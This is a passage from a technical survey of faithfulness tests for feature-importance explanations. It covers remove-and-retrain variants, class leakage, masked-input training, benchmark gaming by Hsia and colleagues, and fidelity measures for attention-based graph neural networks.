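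Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think that the usual form of this objection is too weak. They point out that, for a single trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the drop. They object instead that the response to a strange input depends on things that nobody expects an explanation to reflect. Suppose a model learns the sentiment of single words, and the experimenter measures each word's importance by replacing it with a mask token, a placeholder that never appeared in training. Every score then compares the output for a word with the output for a lone placeholder. The training data did not determine the output for the placeholder, so it depends largely on the random seed and on settings chosen before training.

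The choice of filler matters for the same reason. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five ways. They deleted them, replaced them with the mask token, blocked attention to them, set their vectors to zero, or averaged the predictions over words that another language model suggested for the gaps. Because the missing words were the same each time, any difference in accuracy came from the filler. The mask token and blocked attention reduced accuracy the least. On single sentences from film reviews, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with the mask token. Averaging over suggested words was regularly more than ten points worse than the best filler, although it produces the most natural text. Accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar an input is, since an ordinary filler word can still lead the model to the wrong answer.

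### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed giving the model a chance to get used to the gaps. Their retraining test, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every image by importance, in the training set as well as the test set.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images. Hooker and colleagues trained five for each setting, to average out differences between runs.
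4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy after random removal.

If the ranking is good, accuracy falls faster than it does with random removal.

They checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, computed as

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

The label is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The values $z$, $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are drawn at random for each example, while $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ are fixed lists of 16 numbers. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four features contain information about $z$. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the order were a good one. With retraining, accuracy did not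 fall until those 12 features, 75% of the total, were gone.

Hooker and colleagues treat the early fall in accuracy as an error that retraining corrects, but it may reflect what the original model relies on. In the formula, the term $\mathbf{d}\eta$ adds a shared disturbance to all 16 features, typically about ten times as large as the signal. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate this disturbance and subtract it. A model that does this relies on those features, so its accuracy should fall when they are removed. A retrained model can cancel the disturbance with the four informative features alone. The test without retraining may therefore correctly identify the features the original model uses, while ROAR identifies those that contain the information.

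Several popular methods did poorly when ROAR tested them on photographs. These are the ImageNet accuracies after removing the 90% of pixels that each method ranked as most important and retraining the model. Lower accuracy means a better ranking.

| Ranking | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 |
| Gradients | 66.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4 |
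| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.1 |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.4 |

The edge detector does not use the network, yet it outperformed gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a variant of gradients that blocks negative signals). All three had seemed to work when Hooker and colleagues tested them without retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients from 15 noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of such gradients. Hooker and colleagues did not test attention. Their study also required training five networks on each of 540 altered data sets.

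### What a retrained model can recover

Suppose that two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal. Both are 0 in half the examples and 1 in the other half, and the label is the same number. One model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Another outputs 1 if either feature is 1. Removing a feature means setting it to 0. The accuracies are then as follows:

| Removed | Model that outputs $x_1$ | Model that outputs "$x_1$ or $x_2$" | Either model after retraining |
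|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| $x_2$ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

For the model that outputs $x_1$, a heatmap with all its weight on $x_1$ is faithful. Removing $x_1$ from the trained model's input confirms this, but ROAR shows no drop in accuracy because the retrained model learns to use $x_2$. ROAR can also overrate a heatmap. One that highlights both features produces the largest possible drop, although the original model never uses $x_2$.

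The last column is the same for both models because retraining keeps only the original model's ranking. A retraining test therefore measures what information about the label remains in the data, not what one trained model relied on.

The model that outputs "$x_1$ or $x_2$" works like the "waste or boring" classifier, so leave-one-out again gives both features a score of zero. Such duplicates are common in real text. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) gives the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful". Neighbouring pixels also share much of their information, as do correlated genes in models of cells.

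Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different network from the one that produced the ranking. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't drop, either the pixels were useless to that network or other pixels contain the same information. They expect duplicates to cause a sudden fall in accuracy once the last copy is removed, so they test several levels of removal. This helps detect duplicates, but it can't show which copy the original network used.

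Features that work only in combination cause a different problem, which affects any test that removes or keeps features in a fixed order. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) describes three features. The first two determine the label together but reveal little about it separately, while the third almost determines it alone. The best single feature is the third, but the best pair is the first two. No ranking can put the third feature first and also put the other two in the first two places, so even an ideal heatmap will look poor either when the experimenter keeps one feature or when they keep two.

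### Updating the ranking

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) deals with duplicates by recomputing the ranking after each removal. Its method, Recursive ROAR, masks the top 10% of the words, trains a new model, ranks the remaining words by their importance to it, masks the next 10%, and so on. In the example with two equal features, suppose it removes $x_1$ first. The new model has to use $x_2$, so a faithful heatmap highlights $x_2$, and Recursive ROAR removes it next. On the artificial data with 16 features, Recursive ROAR with a linear model's weights gave the same curve as the correct order, while ordinary ROAR did worse.

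To summarise each curve in one number, Madsen and colleagues measure the area between it and the curve for random masking. They divide this by the area that would result if performance fell at once to its level on fully masked text. A ranking scores 0% if it is no better than chance and 100% if it is ideal, and a negative score means that it is worse than chance. These are some of the scores for the kind of recurrent classifier that Jain and Wallace had studied:

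| Data set | Attention | Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 |
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 |
| bAbI-3 (questions about artificial stories) | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 |

Attention beat random masking on all eight data sets, though only narrowly on Anemia, and it was among the best rankings on all of them except SST. Madsen and colleagues conclude that attention can be faithful, and that faithfulness depends on both the task and the model. Updating the ranking made a large difference on Diabetes, where the long discharge summaries repeat a lot of information. Ordinary ROAR could not show that gradients were better than chance on Diabetes.

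These results are much more favourable to attention than the correlations of Jain and Wallace, but the two measure different things. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter's test of attention weights as a guide, these results show that attention finds words that are informative about the label, not that any one trained model relied on those words. Madsen and colleagues say that the test evaluates an architecture and not a specific model. They also tested RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, but left out its attention because there is no single accepted way to turn the weights of many heads into one ranking.

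The test takes a lot of computation because every step requires training a new model and computing new importance scores for the whole data set. This rules out slow methods such as Shapley values and makes the test difficult to run on large language models.

### When the gaps give away the answer

A retrained model can learn the label from the pattern of removed pixels, a problem called class leakage. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) imagine a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A reasonable heatmap highlights the object, and the experimenter covers it with grey. The grey patch is now always where the object was, so a new network can learn to find the patch instead. Accuracy stays high, so the heatmap scores poorly on ROAR.

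Rong and colleagues analyse the problem with mutual information, the measure that Wen and colleagues applied to hidden states. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the image after the gaps have been filled. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side is the information the altered image contains about the class, which limits how accurate a retrained model can be. On the right, $I(C;x' \mid M)$ is what the image adds once the mask is known, and the test should measure this term. $I(C;M)$ is the information the mask's shape contains about the class, and $I(C;M \mid x')$ is what the mask would still add once the altered image is known.

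In the left-or-right task, the class carries one bit of information if both sides are equally common. The mask reveals the class completely, so $I(C;M)$ is 1, and the remaining background adds nothing, so $I(C;x' \mid M)$ is 0. If the grey filler occurs nowhere else in the pictures, the image reveals the mask, so $I(C;M \mid x')$ is also 0. The total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the filler blended perfectly into the background, the image would not show where the gaps were, so $I(C;M \mid x')$ would be 1 and the total 0. The retrained network could then only guess, which is the correct result for a heatmap that found the object.

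The effect is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network only on masks from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With the masks from one explanation method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), hides the gaps by replacing each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each diagonal one 1/12. If some neighbours are missing too, the averages depend on one another, so ROAD solves the equations for all the gaps together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot detect the averaging, and runs the original model on the result without retraining.

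Blending the gaps into the image changed how the methods ranked. Rong and colleagues compared four versions of Integrated Gradients by removing the most important pixels first. When they filled the gaps with a fixed colour and retrained the model, the version that uses SmoothGrad (a plain average over noisy copies of the image) came last and VarGrad came second. When they blended the gaps, SmoothGrad came first and VarGrad last. Hooker and colleagues had used a fixed colour on larger photographs and found that VarGrad did far better than chance, while SmoothGrad did no better than chance.

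Blending also made the results more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed colour and retraining, and 0.61 with blended gaps. Retraining also made much less difference with blending. When they removed the most important pixels first, the correlation between results with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. Evaluating one method took about 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR. Two tests can share an error, so consistency does not prove that ROAD is correct, but the disagreement between the two removal orders is good evidence against the fixed colour.

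Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* that ROAD works only where neighbouring features resemble one another, which in practice limits it to images. Qin and colleagues add that it fails when very few pixels remain, because too few are left to average. In their extreme example of leakage, a selector and a predictor trained together reached 72% accuracy from a single pixel in an irrelevant part of the image, because the selector encoded the label in the pixel's position.

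Park and colleagues also object that both ROAR and ROAD remove each pixel completely or not at all. If either of two pixels is enough to distinguish two images, accuracy falls only when both are removed, so the test cannot show which of them a ranking put first. Their alternative shifts the whole image away from the direction of the explanation, then uses a generative model to make the result realistic again. This method suits gradients better than attention, because attention weights are non-negative and do not indicate whether a pixel should become lighter or darker.

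### Rankings that depend on the label

Leakage also arises when the experimenter ranks words by their importance to the correct label, which is common in benchmarks. Madsen and colleagues describe film reviews in which "and" is somewhat more common in positive sentences. A ranking might mark it as important in positive reviews but not in negative ones. After masking, "and" remains only in negative reviews, so a retrained model can use the word to predict the label. Madsen and colleagues attribute to this kind of leakage a rise in RoBERTa's performance on bAbI-3 after more than half the words were masked.

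In their view, leakage can make a ranking seem less faithful than it is, but never more faithful. The gradients in this study depended on the correct label and attention weights do not, so part of attention's lead over gradients may come from leakage through the label, which affects only the gradients. Attention can still leak the class, as in the left-or-right example, where the heatmap reveals the class without using the label.

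If the test keeps the top-ranked features instead of removing them, a ranking that depends on the label can seem better than it is. Jethani and colleagues imagine a hospital discharge summary that contains the words "denies chest pain". Given the full text, the patient's chance of readmission is 55%. If the explanation omits "denies", the chance appears to be 80%. They prove that when a ranking uses the true label, a subset of the features can predict that label better than the full input. On average, this cannot happen with a ranking that does not depend on any class, such as an attention map.

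They then tested ten explanation methods on electrocardiograms, retinal photographs and discharge summaries. For many of the methods that used the true label, the evaluator performed better with only some of the features than with all of them. Errors in the evaluator could also cause this, but two methods that cannot leak the label exceeded the full-input result by less or not at all. Using the predicted label instead of the true one prevents this leakage, but the explanation may then make the prediction look more certain than it is.

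One approach trains a separate evaluator model on inputs with features removed at random. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) introduced this approach as EVAL-X, to detect explanations that encode the prediction in the choice of features. The same evaluator can be used to test any number of feature rankings, because its training doesn't depend on which features a particular ranking removes. However, the evaluator may behave differently from the model being explained.

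### Training the model to handle gaps

Training the model itself on inputs with gaps avoids the need for a separate evaluator. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every text to each training batch, with at least half of its words removed at random. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six data sets, but accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The choice of filler for the missing words made almost no difference.

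But explanations of these models scored worse. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, a random search for the most damaging words to remove lowered ordinary models' confidence by 56 points and the specially trained models' confidence by only 32. Hase and colleagues argue that ordinary models are easier to "explain" because a search can find strange inputs that push their confidence close to 0 or 1. This probably accounts for much of the difference, but a model that has learned to handle missing words may also rely on more clues at once, so that no small set of words is as necessary to it.

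Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to gaps of any size. In each training batch, half of the texts stay complete and the other half lose a random share of their words, anywhere from none to all. RoBERTa lost no accuracy on complete texts across 16 data sets, although training took roughly twice as long and was sometimes unstable on two artificial tasks. Madsen et al. used a statistical test to compare the model's internal activity on masked test texts with its activity on randomly masked validation texts. They found no sign of distribution shift except at full masking on a few data sets, though such a test cannot prove that there is no shift.

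With this model, the recursive test needs no retraining. The experimenter masks the top-ranked 10% of the words, ranks the rest again with the same model, and repeats. Gradients scored 40% on SST and 96% on bAbI-2, up from 26% and 58% under Recursive ROAR. Both the model and the test had changed, so the figures do not show why the scores rose. Leave-one-out scores that distinguish supporting words from opposing ones reached 171% on SST. Scores can exceed 100% because removing only the supporting words can push the model towards the opposite answer, making it less accurate than guessing.

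This design comes closest of these to measuring what a particular model relies on, because the experimenter can test the same model that people use. But the model has to be trained this way from the start, so the method doesn't work on ordinary models already in use. The experiments cover only masked language models, which learn by filling in missing words, and none of the nine rankings they compare comes from attention. For graphs, researchers have developed separate ways to make missing edges familiar to a network.

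### Optimising the score

A removal score depends only on the model and the order of the features, so a program can search for the order with the best score. Zhou and Shah did this with a beam search, which builds the ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. They maximised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency for a sentiment classifier on SST. The search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, 0.612 for an approximation of Shapley values, 0.509 for leave-one-out and 0.218 for a random order.

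They ask why anyone would use a method that does not optimise the score if the score measures the quality of an explanation. They considered the objection that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it, but found no strong evidence that the search exploited quirks of the model. The search also did well on average on other removal scores and was competitive in tests with known answers. However, they deleted words from the input to an ordinary model, and Hase and colleagues suspect that searches benefit from strange inputs in this setting. The case for optimising is stronger for a model that has learned to handle missing words. Madsen and colleagues used a similar search on such a model, and it had the highest score on SST, at 187%.

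Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised the scores without changing the explanations. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text was complete, consisted only of highlighted words, or had lost its highlighted words. Their program passed complete texts to the original classifier, so the predictions and heatmaps stayed the same. It set the probability of the original prediction to zero when the highlighted words were missing, and to one when only the highlighted words were present.

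On film reviews, this manipulation raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.18 to 0.89. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's unmanipulated score of 0.38. Hsia and colleagues also obtained the best possible scores on EVAL-X with explanations that only encoded the label, although EVAL-X was meant to detect such encoding. An extractor could encode the label by selecting a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one.

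Few researchers would build such a program, but it proves that two models can behave identically on every real text and still have very different removal scores. Comparing several rankings on one ordinary model is therefore safer than comparing scores between models.

The designs answer different questions, and each has its own cost:

| Design | Question it answers | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
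| Removal from a trained model | How does this model respond when these features are missing? | The response may be due to the strange input |
| Leave-one-out | How does this model respond when one feature is missing? | Misses features that duplicate each other |
| ROAR | How well can a new model do the task without these features? | Many training runs; duplicates and class leakage |
| Recursive ROAR | Do rankings from successive models find the remaining information? | Even more computation; class leakage; no verdict on a single model |
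| ROAD | How does this model respond when blended pixels replace these ones? | Images only; needs enough remaining pixels |
| Separate evaluator trained on random gaps | How well do the selected features predict the label? | Evaluates a different model; an explanation can encode the label |
| Model trained to handle gaps | How does this model respond to gaps it has learned to handle? | Requires special training |
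| Search for the best score | Which ranking does this score favour for this model? | May exploit strange inputs |

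## Removing edges from graph networks

Researchers test explanations of graph networks with two scores that correspond to the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of DeYoung and colleagues. Fid+ removes the explanation from the graph, while Fid− keeps only the explanation. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, write them as

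$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat P(Y) - \hat P^{+}(Y)\right], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat P(Y) - \hat P^{-}(Y)\right]$$

where $\hat P(Y)$ is the probability that the network gives to label $Y$ for the whole graph, $\hat P^{+}(Y)$ the probability without the explanation, and $\hat P^{-}(Y)$ the probability for the explanation alone. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over graphs.

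Suppose a network predicts that a molecule causes mutations with probability 0.90. The probability falls to 0.30 without the highlighted bonds and is 0.85 with only those bonds. Fid+ is 0.60, so the bonds are largely necessary, and Fid− is 0.05, so they are nearly sufficient. A good explanation has a high Fid+ and a low Fid−. Some researchers subtract Fid− from Fid+, which gives 0.55 here. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) instead takes the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−, which gives 0.74.

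Papers differ in how they define these scores. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) uses the absolute size of each change instead of the signed change. If keeping only the explanation raises the probability by 0.3 for one graph and lowers it by 0.3 for another, the signed Fid− averages to 0, a perfect score, while the absolute version is 0.3. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) reports one minus the absolute Fid−, so that higher is better. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reverses the names. Its Fidelity+ starts from an empty input and adds the top-ranked features, and its Fidelity− removes edges. Anyone comparing "Fid+" scores from two papers should therefore check the formulas first.

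### Attention weights as edge scores

The simplest way to turn graph attention into an explanation is to average each edge's attention weights over all layers and heads. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* that an average ignores the route by which information reaches the target node, whose label the network predicts. They trace these routes in a computation tree. The target node is at the root, the nodes that send it messages in the last layer are one level below, and so on down to the first layer. The same edge can appear several times.

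In their example, a two-layer network classifies node 27, which has an edge from node 40. In the second layer this edge has a weight of 0.25 and delivers its message directly. In the first layer it has a weight of 0.9, but node 27 must then pass the information on to itself in the second layer, where its weight on itself is 0.25. Their method, GATT, multiplies the weights along each route and adds the routes together:

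$$0.25 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.475$$

The plain average is 0.575. The difference matters more for distant edges. If an edge from node 70 to node 40 had a weight of 0.9 in both layers, its average would be 0.9, well above that of the edge into node 27. But node 70's information can reach node 27 only through node 40, so GATT would give the edge 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. GATT's calculation resembles attention rollout, except that it scores edges instead of tokens. Like rollout, it leaves out the content of the messages and whether they support or oppose the predicted class.

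Shin and colleagues tested GATT on four networks of scientific papers linked by citations (Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and Arxiv) and three networks of university web pages (Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin). They chose 100 random target nodes in each network, weakened every relevant edge in turn and recorded how much the probability of the predicted class dropped. The table gives the correlation between this drop and each edge's score in two-layer models with one attention head. GAT is the original graph attention network, and GATv2 is the version by Brody and colleagues that can rank neighbours differently for each node.

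| Data set | GATT, GAT | Average, GAT | GATT, GATv2 | Average, GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Citeseer | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pubmed | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Arxiv | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Cornell | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Texas | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Wisconsin | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Random scores had correlations between −0.08 and 0.06. Shin and colleagues conclude that attention-based graph networks are "highly explainable" if one processes the weights properly. The improvement over averaging is large for the original design. For GATv2, the correlations are so low that the conclusion seems unjustified, although GATT still predicted fairly well which edges would change the predicted class, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.997 for two-layer networks. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen edge that changes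 the class scores higher than one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Random scores, however, had an AUROC of 0.13 on Pubmed, which suggests that very few edges there changed any prediction and that the figure is unreliable.

The way the test weakens edges may also favour attention. To avoid unfamiliar inputs, it sets an edge's score to zero before the softmax instead of deleting the edge, so the edge keeps some weight. For example, three neighbours with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Setting the first score to zero reduces that neighbour's weight to 0.21. Setting the third to zero changes nothing, and an edge with a negative score would gain weight. The size of the intervention thus depends on the attention score, which helps any explanation based on attention to correlate with the result. GATv2's scores can more easily be strongly negative, which may be one reason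 for its low correlations.

An edge's position in the tree also accounts for much of the improvement. A simplified GATT adds up an edge's weights every time it appears, without multiplying along the routes. On Cora, its correlation was 0.77 with two layers, compared with about 0.85 for the full method, and 0.64 with three layers, compared with about 0.86. Edges near the target appear more often, so they score higher almost regardless of their weights. Shin and colleagues kept the learned weights in every simplified version they tested. A version with equal weights in the same tree would have shown how much the learned weights contribute.

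### Deleting an edge or blocking its message

Di Mauro and colleagues study two more common ways to remove an edge. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph, so the network recalculates everything that depends on which edges exist. Message suppression leaves the graph unchanged and sets the message along the edge to zero.

Suppose node $v$ has three neighbours, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the layer gives each incoming message a coefficient of one divided by the number of neighbours. All three coefficients are 1/3. If an experimenter deletes the edges from $a$ and $b$, node $v$ has one neighbour left and the coefficient of $c$ rises to 1. If the experimenter suppresses the two messages instead, the coefficient of $c$ stays at 1/3. Let the messages be 1, 2 and 6. The total that reaches $v$ is

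| Operation | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1 + 2 + 6)/3 | 3 |
| Delete the edges from $a$ and $b$ | 1 × 6 | 6 |
| Suppress the messages from $a$ and $b$ | 1/3 × 6 | 2 |

Deletion raises the total by 3 and suppression lowers it by 1, although both remove the same two messages. The two-word film review ("film" and "waste") had the same ambiguity.

Di Mauro and colleagues show where the difference comes from. If $E$ is the set of all edges, $U$ the set of removed ones and the layer adds up its messages, the two operations differ in the first layer by

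$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v)\in E\setminus U}\left[c_{uv}(E\setminus U) - c_{uv}(E)\right]\psi_{uv}$$

where $\psi_{uv}$ is the message from $u$ to $v$ and $c_{uv}$ its coefficient, calculated with the edges in the brackets. The sum covers only the surviving edges. In the example it is (1 − 1/3) × 6 = 4, the difference between 6 and 2. A larger change in the coefficients need not mean a larger difference, because changes to positive and negative messages can cancel.

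The two operations always agree if every layer meets two conditions and the final prediction depends only on the nodes' final vectors:

1. Adding a message of zero does not change the combined message. A sum has this property. A mean does not, because the zero still counts in the number it divides by.
2. The coefficient of a surviving edge does not depend on which other edges exist.

The proof goes layer by layer. Both operations start from the same node features, so the surviving messages are the same in the first layer. Under the two conditions, their totals are also the same, so every node gets the same new vector and the argument repeats for the next layer. The Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) meets both conditions because it adds up messages with a fixed coefficient of 1. The graph convolutional network (GCN) fails the second because its coefficients depend on how many neighbours each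 node has.

Attention also fails the second condition, because the softmax divides a deleted edge's weight among the others. If the deleted edges held half the total, every remaining weight in the first layer doubles. In later layers, the attention scores also change because the node vectors have changed. Di Mauro and colleagues tested untrained networks on a small irregular graph, removing every possible set of edges. The largest difference in output between the two operations was 0 for GIN, 0.605 for GCN and 0.715 for GATv2.

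They do not regard either operation as the correct one. Deletion shows how the network would respond if two atoms had no bond, but the resulting molecule may be impossible. Suppression shows how the network responds when one message is missing and the rest of the graph stays in place, but it can produce internal values that never occurred in training. An attention weight is the coefficient on a message, so suppressing the message amounts to setting that weight to zero and leaving the others unchanged. Suppression therefore seems the more natural test of an attention weight. A chemist who reads the heatmap as a claim about bonds would probably prefer deletion.

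### Building a ranking one way and testing it another

Many explanation methods also perturb the network while building a ranking, so Di Mauro and colleagues checked whether a ranking scores better when the test removes edges in the same way as the method that built it. They built two rankings with integrated gradients, which attaches a gate to every edge, opens all the gates gradually from 0 to 1 and adds up how sensitive the output is to each gate along the way. For the structural ranking, the gate acts before the network calculates its coefficients or attention weights. For the message ranking, it acts afterwards, on the message itself.

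They then tested both rankings with both operations. They removed the top-ranked 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of the edges, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change in output, so a larger area means that the ranking found edges with more effect. Write $F_{SM}$ for the area when a structural ranking ($S$) faces a message-suppression test ($M$), and likewise for the other three pairs. The comparisons are

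$$C_S = F_{SS} - F_{MS}, \qquad C_M = F_{MM} - F_{SM}, \qquad D = C_S + C_M$$

$C_S$ is the structural ranking's lead under deletion, and $C_M$ is the message ranking's lead under suppression. If both are positive, each ranking outperforms the other under its own operation. The interaction $D$ is positive if the structural ranking does relatively better under deletion than under suppression, which can happen even if one ranking outperforms the other in both tests.

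The experiment covered nine data sets of whole graphs, including molecules, online discussions and artificial graphs with planted shapes. For each combination of data set and architecture, Di Mauro and colleagues trained 40 networks, with ten random seeds at each of four depths, and explained up to 50 test graphs per network. The nine GIN combinations served as controls, since the theory predicts no difference between the operations for GIN. In these controls, the largest difference in the output for the predicted class was less than 0.00001, which is rounding error.

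Of the other combinations, they left out those for a toxicity data set whose classifiers had barely learned the task. Eleven remained, eight with GCN and three with GATv2. The interaction was positive in 10 of the 11, and each ranking won under its own operation in nine. These are some of the results:

| Data set and network | $C_S$ | $C_M$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACE (molecules), GCN | 0.484 | 0.353 | 0.838 |
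| BACE, GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.533 |
| MUTAG (molecules), GATv2 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.297 |
| Synth-Dist (distance between two shapes), GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| BA-2Motifs (type of planted shape), GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

On Synth-Dist, the message ranking performed best under both operations. BA-2Motifs was the only combination without a clear interaction, because its 95% confidence interval (−0.561 to 0.064) included zero.

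The results also depended on how edges were grouped and which output was measured. Each connection in these graphs consists of two one-way edges, and the main test ranks and removes them separately. When Di Mauro and colleagues treated each pair as one connection, the interaction was positive and each ranking won under its own operation in all 11 combinations. The result for BA-2Motifs changed from −0.263 to 0.332. Measuring the probability of the predicted class instead of the network's raw output for it left the counts at 10 and nine, but some of the combinations counted were different.

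They repeated the experiment with GNNExplainer, a popular method that learns a mask over the edges of each graph. Each ranking did better under its own operation in only four of 11 combinations. Repeated runs of GNNExplainer on the same graph often gave very different rankings, so this part of the study is exploratory. Even when the ranking was held fixed, though, the two operations gave clearly different scores in seven of the 11.

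The experiment evaluated the removal test and ranked no explanations based on attention weights, so it is unknown whether attention would do better under deletion or suppression. The main comparison included only three attention networks, all on molecules, so it is also unclear how far the result extends to attention on other graphs. The experiment does show that changing what "remove" means in the code could reverse the order of two explanation methods. Studies of attention-based graph networks should therefore report which removal operation they used, and preferably give results for both.

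### Small subgraphs as unfamiliar inputs

Distribution shift is a particular problem for Fid−, because an explanation on its own is usually much smaller than the graphs the network was trained on. In MUTAG, a collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, the accepted explanation for many positive labels is a group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms. Zheng and colleagues point out that this group has only two bonds. A network trained on whole molecules may misclassify such a fragment even if it relied on that group when classifying the whole molecule. Amara and colleagues found signs of this when they plotted a network's internal vectors for MUTAG and saw that valid toxic fragments lay closer to non-toxic molecules than to toxic ones.

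The resulting scores can favor bad explanations. Amara and colleagues compared explanation methods with three artificial edge rankings: Truth, which puts the annotated edges first, Inverse, which puts them last, and Random. Inverse had by far the best faithfulness score on a set of handwritten digits converted into graphs, and Random had the best on BA-2Motifs.

Their remedy, GInX-Eval, adapts ROAR to graphs, but it continues training the original network on the reduced graphs instead of training a new one. The score GInX($t$), after removal of the top-ranked fraction $t$ of the edges, is one minus the accuracy. A second score, EdgeRank, gives more credit for losses that come early:

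$$\mathrm{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\ldots,0.8}(1-t)\left[\mathrm{GInX}(t+0.1)-\mathrm{GInX}(t)\right]$$

Losing ten points of accuracy by removing the first tenth of the edges adds 0.1, while losing ten points between 80% and 90% removal adds 0.02.

To check the procedure, Amara and colleagues used artificial graphs that contain either a house or a grid. Without further training, accuracy fell for all three artificial rankings, including Inverse. With further training, accuracy fell sharply for Truth after 10% of the edges were removed and for Random after 20%, but did not fall for Inverse. They then tested twelve explanation methods on six data sets and found that several, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, did no better than Random. GNNExplainer and GSAT did better than these but were only competitive with Random and Truth. GSAT is a self-explainable network that learns its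 edge scores through a form of attention with random sampling.

On every data set except Benzene, removing random edges hurt performance about as much as removing the annotated edges. Because the test barely distinguishes these two baselines, it reveals little about the methods that fall between them, and scoring no better than random is only weak evidence against a method. Amara and colleagues suggest that informative edges depend so strongly on one another that losing a few of them is enough to hurt performance. GInX-Eval also shares ROAR's main limitation, since further training can teach the network to use edges that it previously ignored.

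The method of removing edges also affects the result. Amara and colleagues compared deleting edges with keeping them in the graph at a weight of zero. On MUTAG, they removed 90% of the edges, following the Truth order, and continued training. Accuracy fell by 28% when the edges were deleted and by 10% when their weights were set to zero. They infer that the network can still learn from zero-weight edges, so they prefer deletion.

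Zheng and colleagues wanted a test that works without retraining, because an experimenter may only be able to query the network. Their Robust Fidelity deletes a random part of the explanation instead of all of it, and averages over many such deletions. The counterpart of Fid− deletes a random part of the rest of the graph. If each edge of a two-edge explanation has a 30% chance of deletion, both edges survive 49% of the time, exactly one disappears 42% of the time, and both disappear 9% of the time, so most of the test graphs are close to the original. But this weaker intervention will often miss the effect of two edges that can replace each other.

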